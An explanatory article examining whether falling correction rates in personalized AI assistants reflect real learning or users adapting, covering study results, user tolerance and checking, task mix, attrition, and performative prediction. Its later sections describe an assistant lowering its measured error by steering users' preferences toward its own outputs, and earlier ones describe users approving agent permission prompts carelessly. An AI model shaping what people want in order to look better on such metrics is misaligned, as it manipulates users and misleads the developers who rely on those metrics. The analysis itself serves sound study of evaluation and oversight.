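# Falling correction rates in personalized AI assistants: did the model change or the user?

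## What correction counts and first-pass acceptance measure

A personalized AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model (LLM), that adapts to one user in tasks such as drafting reports, writing software and planning trips. A correction is a user's response to an output that missed what they wanted, such as an edit, a complaint or a request for another attempt. Developers log corrections because ordinary use produces them without extra work, and they often take a falling number as proof that the assistant has learned what its user wants.

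Whether a user corrects an output depends on both the output and the user's target, which is the output that user would want for that task at that time. Corrections become rarer if the outputs move toward the target or if the target moves toward the outputs. In the second case, a developer who attributes the drop to the assistant's learning will mistake the user's adaptation for the assistant's.

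Suppose an editor likes short, plain reports of about 400 words. The assistant's model default, which is how it behaves with no information about the person asking, is to write formal reports of about 900 words. Wordy defaults like this are realistic and hard to override. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) told four LLMs directly how each simulated user wanted to be served. On the five hardest settings, including "Terse", only 60% of replies followed the setting well even when the model had correctly selected it, compared with 95% on the other 25 settings. Under "Terse" and two similar settings, the models kept adding reasons and options beyond what the setting allowed.

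### How developers personalize an assistant

One method gives the assistant a memory of past sessions. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) describes a typical loop. Before acting, the assistant searches its memory for a relevant preference and asks the user if it finds none. If the user objects after it acts ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), an LLM decides whether the remark contains something worth keeping, and if so, the assistant revises its memory. If the user says nothing, the memory doesn't change, so the system in effect treats silence as agreement.

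A written profile is simpler. The user or the developer puts the preferences into standing instructions that the assistant reads before every task. The editor, for example, might write "400 words, no formal phrases". The weakness of this method, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, is that users may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them. In products, a profile and a memory can be hard to tell apart. According to GitHub's documentation, its coding assistant Copilot has a memory that stores "implied or stated" preferences and applies them in every project the user works on.

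The third method is further training, which changes the model itself. Misra and colleagues derive three training signals from each edit. The edited text is an example to imitate, the draft and the edited text form a pair in which the user preferred the edited text, and the size of the edit is a quantity that training tries to minimize. They train separate models on these signals, and during use a selection algorithm learns to favor the model whose drafts have received the smallest edits. The edits may come from many people or, for personalization, from one.

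### Five metrics from one log

Here is an invented log of the first ten reports the assistant drafts for the editor. "Words changed" compares the first draft with the editor's final text. "Turns" counts messages from both sides, so a request followed by one draft is two turns.

| Report | What the editor did | Corrections | Words changed | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for a shorter version, then for plainer wording, then edited by hand | 3 | 620 | 6 |
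| 2 | Asked for a shorter version, then edited by hand | 2 | 540 | 4 |
| 3 | Asked for a shorter version | 1 | 480 | 4 |
| 4 | Edited by hand | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| 5 | Kept the draft | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Asked for a shorter version, then edited by hand | 2 | 310 | 4 |
| 7 | Replaced four words | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | Kept the draft | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | Edited by hand | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| 10 | Kept the draft | 0 | 0 | 2 |

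The correction count is the number of corrections, here 11. The correction rate is the share of outputs that the user corrects at least once, here seven in ten. First-pass acceptance is the share of outputs that the user accepts with little or no rework. If "minimal" rework is defined as changing at most five words, reports 5, 7, 8 and 10 pass. Report 7 counts as both corrected and accepted, so the two percentages add up to more than 100.

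Edit distance measures how much the user changed the text. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters, words or the word fragments that LLMs process. It is a poor measure of effort. The editor typed one line asking for report 3 to be cut by more than half, and the log recorded 480 changed words. Turns to completion is the number of messages before the user stops.

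| Metric | All ten reports | Reports 1–5 | Reports 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction count | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Correction rate | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| First-pass acceptance | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean edit distance (words) | 219 | 358 | 81 |
| Mean turns to completion | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Every metric improves from the first half to the second. Most developers would be pleased with this log.

Companies use similar measures. In *Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (2026), Thoughtworks recommends first-pass acceptance to software teams as a better early indicator than lines of code. It expects teams that track it to enter a "virtuous cycle" in which AI output needs less correction. In its November update, Thoughtworks warns that activity metrics such as tokens consumed are subject to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), but does not extend the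 warning to acceptance. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* cites a customer, Rakuten, whose agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory.

GitHub (2026) tested versions of Copilot with and without a memory side by side. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without, which GitHub took to mean that developers were "getting the desired results more often". The memory belongs to a code repository rather than a person, but the same reasoning applies to personal memory. Cursor trains Composer, a coding model, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

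Some of these companies know that acceptance rates can mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on it could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters survive in the final code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66,329 logged suggestions at a large technology company. They found that one of the best predictors of whether a developer would accept a suggestion was the share that developer had accepted before. Perhaps the tool served some developers better, but it seems likely that acceptance also reflects the developer's habits.

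### Two studies of agents that learn from corrections

There is good evidence, at least in simulation, that memory reduces corrections. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) paired AI agents with 100 simulated users. An LLM played each user and was given three preferences about the agent's manner, such as bullet points or no pleasantries. Each user brought 20 problems from each of five sets (two in mathematics, the others in logic, general knowledge and medicine), one problem per session, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent. Only the user could see the problem. The user kept a draft answer and updated it only after a reply that was helpful and respected the preferences. If a reply broke a preference, the user demanded a compliant one before going on. The researchers counted these demands, which are corrections, and called the total "user effort".

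After each session, the agent wrote notes on what the user had objected to and read them at the start of the next. With this memory, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B drew 1.96 corrections per session instead of 2.98. Its conversations shortened from 15.96 turns to 14.53, and the share of correct final answers rose from 41.8% to 46.4%. The advantage over the same agent without memory grew fastest in the first five sessions and leveled off in the last ten. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gained almost nothing (2.67 corrections against 2.62) until the researchers trained it to write better notes, which reduced corrections to 2.01.

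When the researchers gave the Llama agent a description of the preferences, it still received between 1.4 and 1.8 corrections per session, depending on the problem set. Part of any correction count therefore comes from agents failing to act on information they already have.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who worked through series of three sessions with and without memory. In the coding series, median conversation length fell from 8 turns in the first session to 6 in the third with memory, and rose from 8 to 10 without it. In a series that mixed writing, mathematics and coding, the median fell from 6 to 4 with memory, and went from 8 to 6 and back to 8 without it. If practice with the tool alone explained the drops with memory, the conversations without memory would have become shorter too.

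*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures an outcome that does not depend on the user complaining. The paper describes a software layer that turns a correction into a lasting rule, records when the rule applies, and attaches an automatic check where possible. Three simulated users, each with a private written profile of preferences, corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks, at most once per question. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and gave it new tasks with no corrections. An LLM compared each answer with the user's profile and recorded a violation if the answer broke any preference that applied.

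With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the violation rates on the new tasks were as follows. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

| Test tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena (474 questions in a shared workspace) | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| MemoryArena (415 travel-planning questions) | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |

Across the three models tested, TellOnce had violation rates of 34.7% to 68.8% on ClawArena and 12.6% to 14.5% on the travel tasks, while task scores stayed roughly level. Correction counts can miss such violations. Under this design, every agent had a correction count of zero during the test phase, including the one that broke a preference on every ClawArena question.

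A smaller test in the same paper used one real user's history with coding agents. An agent with no rules violated 68.4% of the preference checks that applied. The rate was 57.5% with Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, and 29.9% with structured rules with checks. Storing a correction evidently reduces violations much less than enforcing it does.

### From fewer corrections to a better fit

The usual inference runs from fewer corrections to an assistant that fits its user better. Misra and colleagues state it outright: users edit because the response is deficient, and more editing means a more deficient response. Their formal model shows what the inference assumes. Let *x* be a task, *y* the assistant's draft, and *y′* the text after editing, with *y′* = *y* if the user changes nothing. The function *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) gives the probability that the user turns *y* into *y′*, and Δ is the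 edit distance. An assistant π then has the average edit cost

*J*(π) = E[Δ(*y*, *y′*)],

where the average runs over the user's tasks, the drafts that π produces for them, and the edits that *q* produces from the drafts. The function *q* has no date on it. If *q* and the mix of tasks stay fixed, *J* can fall only because π has changed, and the inference is valid. If *q* differs between January and June, *J* can fall while π stays exactly the same. Misra and colleagues do allow for an assistant that trains on one group of users and then serves another, but not for a user who changes because of the assistant.

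Simulated users satisfy the assumption by construction, and this is the best support the inference has. The prompt for the simulated users of Mehri and colleagues calls their preferences "NON-NEGOTIABLE". The profiles in Zhou and colleagues stay fixed throughout. Where experimenters do include change, they schedule it: Liang and colleagues switch preferences between phases of their protocol, and each simulated user in Li and colleagues changes five preferences in episodes that the researchers wrote in advance. No agent in these studies can talk its user into wanting something else. When corrections fall relative to an agent without memory, the improvement has to come from the agent, provided that the simulator follows its instructions. (It does not always. Mehri and colleagues dropped coding from their simulated benchmark because the simulator struggled to behave as intended.)

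None of this carries over to people without further argument. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with 790 moments from the work of five real researchers. It caught 95% of the moments when the researchers had corrected the agent, and named the same underlying preference in 67% of them. That is decent evidence about when people correct an agent, but it doesn't show whether their preferences stay the same over months of use. Mehri and colleagues say their simulator leaves out preferences that evolve over time, among other things. Their study of 19 human participants doesn't test this either, because they assigned the participants fixed preferences and told them to enforce these in every session, over about an hour and a half in total. Participants could add wishes of their own but could not drop the assigned preferences.

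An editor may make fewer corrections by the tenth report because the assistant has learned to write 400 plain words. It's also possible that the assistant still writes 900 formal ones and the editor, after weeks of reading them, has come to think a proper report looks like that. Even leaving aside other causes, such as an editor who has stopped checking, both histories can produce the same ten rows in the log. Since the log doesn't record what the editor wanted, a developer would have to hold either the assistant or the editor's standard fixed and watch the other to tell the two explanations apart.

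## What else can make corrections fall

A correction requires several steps. The assistant produces an output that differs from the user's target. The user checks the output, notices the difference, finds it larger than their tolerance (the gap they would normally leave uncorrected) and decides that fixing it is worth the effort this time. If any step doesn't happen, the log shows an accepted output.

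Let *y* be the output, *t* the target, *d* the gap between them and τ the user's tolerance. Let *v* be what a repair is worth to the user and *k* what it costs in time and trouble. The user corrects *y* only if they check it, notice the gap, and find that *d* > τ and *v* > *k*. Over many outputs this gives

correction rate = P(gap) × P(check) × P(notice) × P(*d* > τ) × P(*v* > *k*),

where each probability applies to the outputs that got through the steps before it.

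Suppose every draft differs at least slightly from what the editor wants. The editor reads 90% of the drafts, notices the gap in 90% of those, minds 90% of the gaps they notice, and thinks 96% of the gaps they mind are worth fixing. The correction rate is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.96, or about 70%, as in the editor's log. If the editor starts reading only 60% of the drafts, the rate falls to 47%. It falls by the same amount if the editor reads as much as before but minds only 60% of the gaps they notice. The editor could mind fewer gaps because the drafts got better, because the editor became more tolerant, or because the editor's target moved toward the drafts.

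The correction rate is also an average over the tasks and users in the log. It can fall when the mix of tasks or users changes, even if every user would correct the assistant as often as before on any given task.

### Seven causes

| Cause | A case | Preference shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit | The assistant learns to write 400 plain words. | No |
| Clearer requests | The editor learns to type "400 words, plain" every time. | No |
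| Less checking | The editor forwards drafts unread on busy days. | No |
| Higher tolerance | The editor still wants 400 words but no longer bothers about 700. | No |
| Moved target | The editor comes to think that a proper report has 900 words. | Yes, if the assistant's drafts caused it |
| Easier tasks | The editor uses the assistant only for routine monthly summaries. | No |
| Departures | Colleagues who disliked the drafts go back to writing their own. | No |

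Preference shaping is a change in the user's targets that the assistant causes. Only the row where the targets change can qualify, and it doesn't always. For example, the editor's target might change because a new manager asks for longer reports.

The assistant may well cause some of the other changes too. An editor who has asked for shorter drafts twenty times without success may stop asking, which is a change in tolerance or in the perceived value of a repair. Offered a 400-word version and a 900-word version at no extra effort, this editor would still choose the shorter one, whereas an editor whose target length has increased would choose the longer one.

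Clearer requests are the hardest cause to tell from better fit, because the outputs improve in both cases. But when requests get clearer, it is the user who has learned, and they would get much of the same improvement from an assistant that remembered nothing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much users contribute. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model rated each user's expertise at the task, partly by how precisely they framed their directions. Sessions with users rated as novices reached verified success (a judgment of success plus hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job. The expertise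 rating also took into account what users asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom, so it only partly measures how clear their requests were.

### Which tasks and users stay in the log

Users choose which tasks to give an assistant, and their choices change with experience. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) chose between using AI and doing the work themselves largely based on whether they could check the result.

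The newcomers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* were cautious because mistakes had worse consequences for them. A user who learns the same caution and stops giving the assistant awkward tasks will correct it less often.

Familiarity with the task also matters. According to *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers were more likely to accept suggestions on tasks they found either highly familiar or highly unfamiliar. They hesitated over tasks they knew but were not fluent in. If a team moves from half-familiar work to work it knows well, acceptance should rise even if the assistant does not change.

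Task mixes shift quickly. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share spent on writing and data analysis doubled from about 10% to 20%. The tasks' estimated value on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%, which suggests they didn't get easier overall. A changing task mix can make an assistant seem to improve when it hasn't, but it can also hide real improvement, because corrections can hold steady or rise when users bring harder work.

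The correction rate can also fall because users leave, even if those who stay behave as before. Suppose 40 of an assistant's 100 users dislike its style and correct 90% of its outputs, while the other 60 correct 30%. If everyone uses it equally often, the correction rate is 54%. If 30 of the dissatisfied users then quit, the rate drops to 39%, but the developer has lost almost a third of its customers.

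The users who struggle most seem to give up more often. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. Giving up on a session isn't the same as leaving the product, but both remove unhappy cases from the data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) calculates how much this could matter for its collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. The captured sessions had a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and were missing from the collection, and each deserved a score of zero, the true mean would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. Changing populations also complicate studies that follow users for months, such as one of Bing Copilot. Statisticians have estimators that account for departing users.

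### Less checking, or a different way of supervising?

Coding agents offer unusually good data on checking, because many of them ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such data to follow how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

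Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervised. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can object at the prompt. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

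This reading is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that the default setting pushes newcomers toward approving each step. Also, not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. People who disliked the tool would also have left before becoming experienced users. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

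Anthropic's figures for its own staff are better evidence of real improvement, because a separate measure of success rose as interventions fell. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude did the judging, and the staff may also have become better at using the tool.

By contrast, a later Anthropic experiment suggests that people often approve actions carelessly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports the experiment, argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so the company had an interest in showing this. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused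 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A better agent can't explain the drop in refusals, because the command was dangerous every time it appeared. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had little to lose, so people working on their own code may be more careful. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Still, the refusal rate was 17% at best, which suggests that many people hardly read these prompts.

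People who stop checking one kind of output may still check others. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans, so a developer who tracked only refused prompts would think users were almost completely satisfied. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is expected, but the contrast with plans is large. Rising approval most likely reflects both less attention and a different way of supervising, in which experienced users pay less attention to individual actions and save more of it for plans and for work that is visibly going wrong.

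Some developers also say they have become less careful about agents' permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they approved requests without much thought when rushed. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers of adaptive permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue or deadlines.

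Some of this inattention is sensible. In the survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Better fit can therefore lead to less checking, and both lower the correction rate. This becomes a problem if the assistant later gets worse at something, because fewer users will be checking. People also rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, according to earlier experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). An assistant that moves from writing paragraphs to writing whole reports may get fewer corrections per page simply because reading everything takes too long.

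Professional experience is different from experience with a tool, and it may also affect how often people accept an assistant's work. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz describes a study of tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Acceptance of the agent's edits rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of professional experience. Schulz suggests that senior developers may direct agents more skillfully, be more confident in judging the code, or give agents better-defined tasks. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), developers with more years of experience also tended to read generated code more carefully (a correlation of 0.27). Careful readers were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68) and less often accepted code that turned out to have bugs (−0.53). High acceptance can evidently go with careful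 checking, so we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone how carefully users checked the code.

Baumann and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects, a practice known as vibe coding, 65.0% of the lines it produced survived. Where people and agents wrote the code together, 55.9% survived. The researchers note that the difference may reflect either better output or less scrutiny. Vibe-coded work introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, against 0.15 for jointly written code, which is evidence against better output. But users objected after roughly 46% of prompts in both kinds of session, so they weren't passive. Perhaps they did check the work, but caught only the problems they could see, such as a broken feature, and missed flaws that show up only in the code.

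Users can also check an assistant's output too late for the metric to count their corrections. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers kept verifying Copilot's suggestions after accepting them. A log that ends at acceptance counts those suggestions as successes, including any the programmer later deletes.

### Accepting a default without coming to prefer it

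A user who reads every word may still leave a poorly fitting response uncorrected, because explaining what they want takes time. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this choice. Each user has a fixed preference θ, a single number such as the ideal length of a report. Across the population, preferences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The AI has information about the distribution but not about the individual user's preference, so without more information it produces μ, the model default.

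The user can send the AI a message *s*, which equals θ plus random noise. A more precise message has less noise but takes more effort. The message stands for the whole exchange, including prompts, follow-up requests and edits, so corrections are one way of explaining oneself. The AI returns a weighted average,

output = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w*μ,

where *w*, the weight on the default, is small for a precise message and 1 if the user explains nothing. By choosing how precise to be, the user in effect chooses *w* to minimize

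*w*²(θ − μ)² + *w*(1 − *w*)σ² + (λ/2) ln(1/*w*).

The first two terms add up to the expected squared distance between the output and the preference, one from the pull toward the default and the other from noise in the message. The last term is the effort of explaining, weighted by λ. It is zero when *w* = 1 and grows without limit as *w* approaches 0, so nobody who uses the AI finds it worthwhile to explain themselves perfectly. The user can also do the task alone, which takes a fixed effort Γ and gives exactly θ.

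The solution sorts users by how far their preference lies from the average. To see it in numbers, suppose the default and the average preference are both 900 words and the standard deviation σ is 300 words. Set λ equal to σ² and Γ to 1.1 times σ². The model then gives these groups:

| What users do | Preferred length | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the default | About 640 to 1,160 words | 61% |
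| Explain what they want | About 335 to 640, or 1,160 to 1,465 | 33% |
| Work alone | Below about 335 or above 1,465 | 6% |

The editor, who wants 400 words, explains. The drafts average about 530 words, because perfecting them would cost more than it is worth, and their typical distance from 400 is about 185 words. A colleague who wants 645 words doesn't explain at all and keeps 900, a miss of 255. In general, the users who end up with the output furthest from their preference are those just inside the group that accepts the default. Castro and colleagues describe them as the users who "lose their voice" the most. People with common preferences lose little because the default already suits them, and people with very unusual preferences have reason to explain or to work alone. (If effort counts as well, the total loss is still highest for the most unusual users.)

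Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs have strictly lower variance than preferences, and that this variance keeps falling as λ rises. The main reason is that every user's expected output, (1 − *w*)θ + *w*μ, is closer to the average than θ is. When users can also work alone, outputs still vary less than preferences if λ is at least half of σ², as it is in the example.

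The model also shows how a correction log can mislead. Suppose deadlines triple the burden of explaining. In the example, nobody explains any more, 71% of users accept the default, and 29% work alone. The log then contains no corrections, although neither the assistant nor what each user wants has changed. If explaining becomes easier instead, users tell the AI more and the outputs fit them better, so a convenient button for requesting changes could increase both corrections and fit.

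The model assumes that users know the AI's default and can predict how much an explanation will help. Real users are less calculating, though these assumptions are more realistic for experienced users than for new ones. The model also reduces preferences to one dimension. But even without most of these assumptions, some people will keep outputs they don't prefer as long as explaining takes effort.

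The effect can build up if developers train the next model on the outputs users kept. Castro and colleagues study a loop in which the AI estimates the population's preferences from the previous round's outputs. Because those outputs vary less than the preferences, the AI underestimates how much people differ and gives more weight to its default, so the same message changes the output less. Users would have to explain themselves more precisely to get an output that fits as well, and many settle for a worse fit, which further narrows the next round of training data.

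How far this "death spiral" goes depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. If everyone uses the AI and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, every output becomes the default after a finite number of rounds (the proof assumes a symmetric, continuous distribution). The correction rate is then zero, even though preferences are as diverse as they were at the start. If preferences are normally distributed, some people are always unusual enough to keep explaining theirs, so the collapse is never complete in finite time. Castro and colleagues believe the variance of the outputs still shrinks toward zero in that case, but have not proved it.

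The option of working alone prevents the collapse. Once the AI serves unusual users badly enough, they stop using it, and their own work brings variety back into the training data. In simulations this can produce a cycle, in which the AI improves, the unusual users return and the narrowing starts again. This depends on developers collecting work that people do without the AI, which they often can't. Deliberately adding human work also helps, but how much depends heavily on whose work it is. In a simulation where preferences had a variance of 1, adding data from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with only 0.05 when the data came from the 50% closest to the average.

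During the spiral, the AI's picture of people's tastes changes, and so does what people will put up with, but the tastes themselves stay fixed. Castro and colleagues suggest that the narrowing could be even stronger if exposure to AI output also changed what people want.

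## Performative prediction: how a model can fit people by moving them

In the model of Castro and colleagues, people's tastes stay the same whatever the AI produces. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, drops that assumption. It studies models whose use changes the data they later have to fit. A traffic app that predicts a clear road can fill the road with drivers and make its prediction false. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, lists chatbots and AI assistants among the systems that influence people this way. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds the same feedback in LLM systems that learn from data their deployment has shaped.

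The problem long predates machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes, so economic theory and statistics alone could not produce a valid one. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some published forecast will still come true, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a square that has the forecast on one axis and the resulting outcome on the other. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at that point is accurate, but it may have helped bring about the outcome it predicted, and a different forecast might have led to a different outcome.

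### The framework

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a theory of machine learning. Let θ stand for the settings of a model and *z* for one piece of data. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on *z*. Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss,

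Risk(θ, *D*) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, a function *D*(θ) that gives the data people will produce once a developer has deployed θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer can test for stability by scoring other models on data already collected under the current one, but to test for optimality, they would have to deploy every other model and let people react to each.

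The last definition measures how strongly people react. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

*W*(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′.

Here *W* is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, people don't react to the model, so the theory reduces to ordinary machine learning, and stable and optimal models are the same.

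Each of these elements has a counterpart in an assistant and its corrections.

| Framework | Personalized assistant |
|---|---|
| Model θ | Whatever determines the outputs: the trained model, its memory of the user, the profile |
| Data *z* | A task, the user's target for it, and how the user treats the output |
| Loss ℓ | The mismatch between output and target, or simply 1 for a correction and 0 for none |
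| Distribution map *D*(θ) | The tasks, targets and habits of users who have been working with θ |
| Sensitivity ε | How far these shift when the assistant changes by one unit |
| Performative risk PR(θ) | The average mismatch, or the correction rate, after users have reacted |
| Stable model | No other version would draw fewer corrections from users as they are now |
| Optimal model | No other version would draw fewer corrections from users as they would become under that version |

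The correction rate of a live product therefore estimates performative risk. Mehri and colleagues simulated users with fixed preferences, so the sensitivity of those users' targets to the model was zero.

### Why retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit a new model to that data, deploy it and start again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions.

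- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. It is shaped like a bowl, and its slope increases by at least γ for each unit that the model moves away from the bottom.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope changes by at most β when the model or the data shift by one unit.
- People's reactions are weak enough, with ε < γ/β.

To see why, take two models a distance *d* apart. By sensitivity, the datasets they bring about are at most ε*d* apart. By smoothness, a shift of that size changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*d*. The average loss on the first dataset has zero slope at its best fit, so the average loss on the second dataset has a slope of at most βε*d* there. Because slopes increase by at least γ per unit of distance, the best fit to the second dataset is at most (εβ/γ)*d* away.

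One round of retraining therefore turns two models a distance *d* apart into two models at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model, called the stable model, from any starting point. After *t* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^*t* times the initial distance.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, the retrained model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people react. If people's reactions change abruptly with the prediction, there may be no stable model. For example, no model is stable if the outcome is 1 whenever the model's prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1.

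As an example where it works, let θ be the formality of an assistant's reports on a numerical scale. Users' mean target is 2 + 0.5θ, so on average they want a formality of 2 if the assistant writes at 0, and half a point more for every point the assistant adds. The loss is half the squared mismatch, ½(*z* − θ)², where *z* is now only the target, so the θ that best fits any group of users is their mean target. Both γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model halves in each round.

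| Assistant's formality | Users' mean target after they react | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (the limit) | 4 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that the assistant had learned what its users want. By the end it does write what they want, but their preference has moved from 2 to 4.

By Hardt's general rule, if the mean target is *s* + *b*θ, where *s* is the part that doesn't depend on the model and *b* is the strength of the feedback, retraining converges to *s*/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* lies between −1 and 1. In the example, this is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. If *b* is 1, there is no stable point, and the assistant and its users keep pushing each other upward. A penalty for large values of θ can stop this, but the model then settles at a different point.

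Hardt calls *s* the stable signal and stresses that retraining preserves its direction, so the ranking of alternatives stays the same even though the absolute numbers change. For example, two groups of users whose own targets are 1 and 2 end up at 2 and 4 if both react with a strength of 0.5. This is reassuring for a system that only has to rank videos, but less so for an assistant, which has to get the level right, such as how formal a report should be. Even the ranking is guaranteed only if everyone reacts equally strongly. If the group that started at 1 reacts with a strength of 0.8, it ends up at 5 and overtakes the other.

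### Learning and steering

Suppose a developer replaces an earlier model φ with a new model θ. The performative risk of the new model splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this is a tautology because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It is useful because it separates two ways of lowering the risk, and neither term depends on what anyone intended. Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's loss on people as they were under the old one, and lowering it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by people reacting to the new model. If it is negative, the model has made people easier to fit, which is steering.

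In the formality example, suppose for simplicity that all users share the same target. The assistant at 0 has a performative risk of ½ × 2² = 2, and the assistant at 4 has a performative risk of 0. But the assistant at 4 is two points above the original users' target, so its risk on them is 2, the same as the old assistant's. The learning term has not improved, so steering accounts for the whole improvement.

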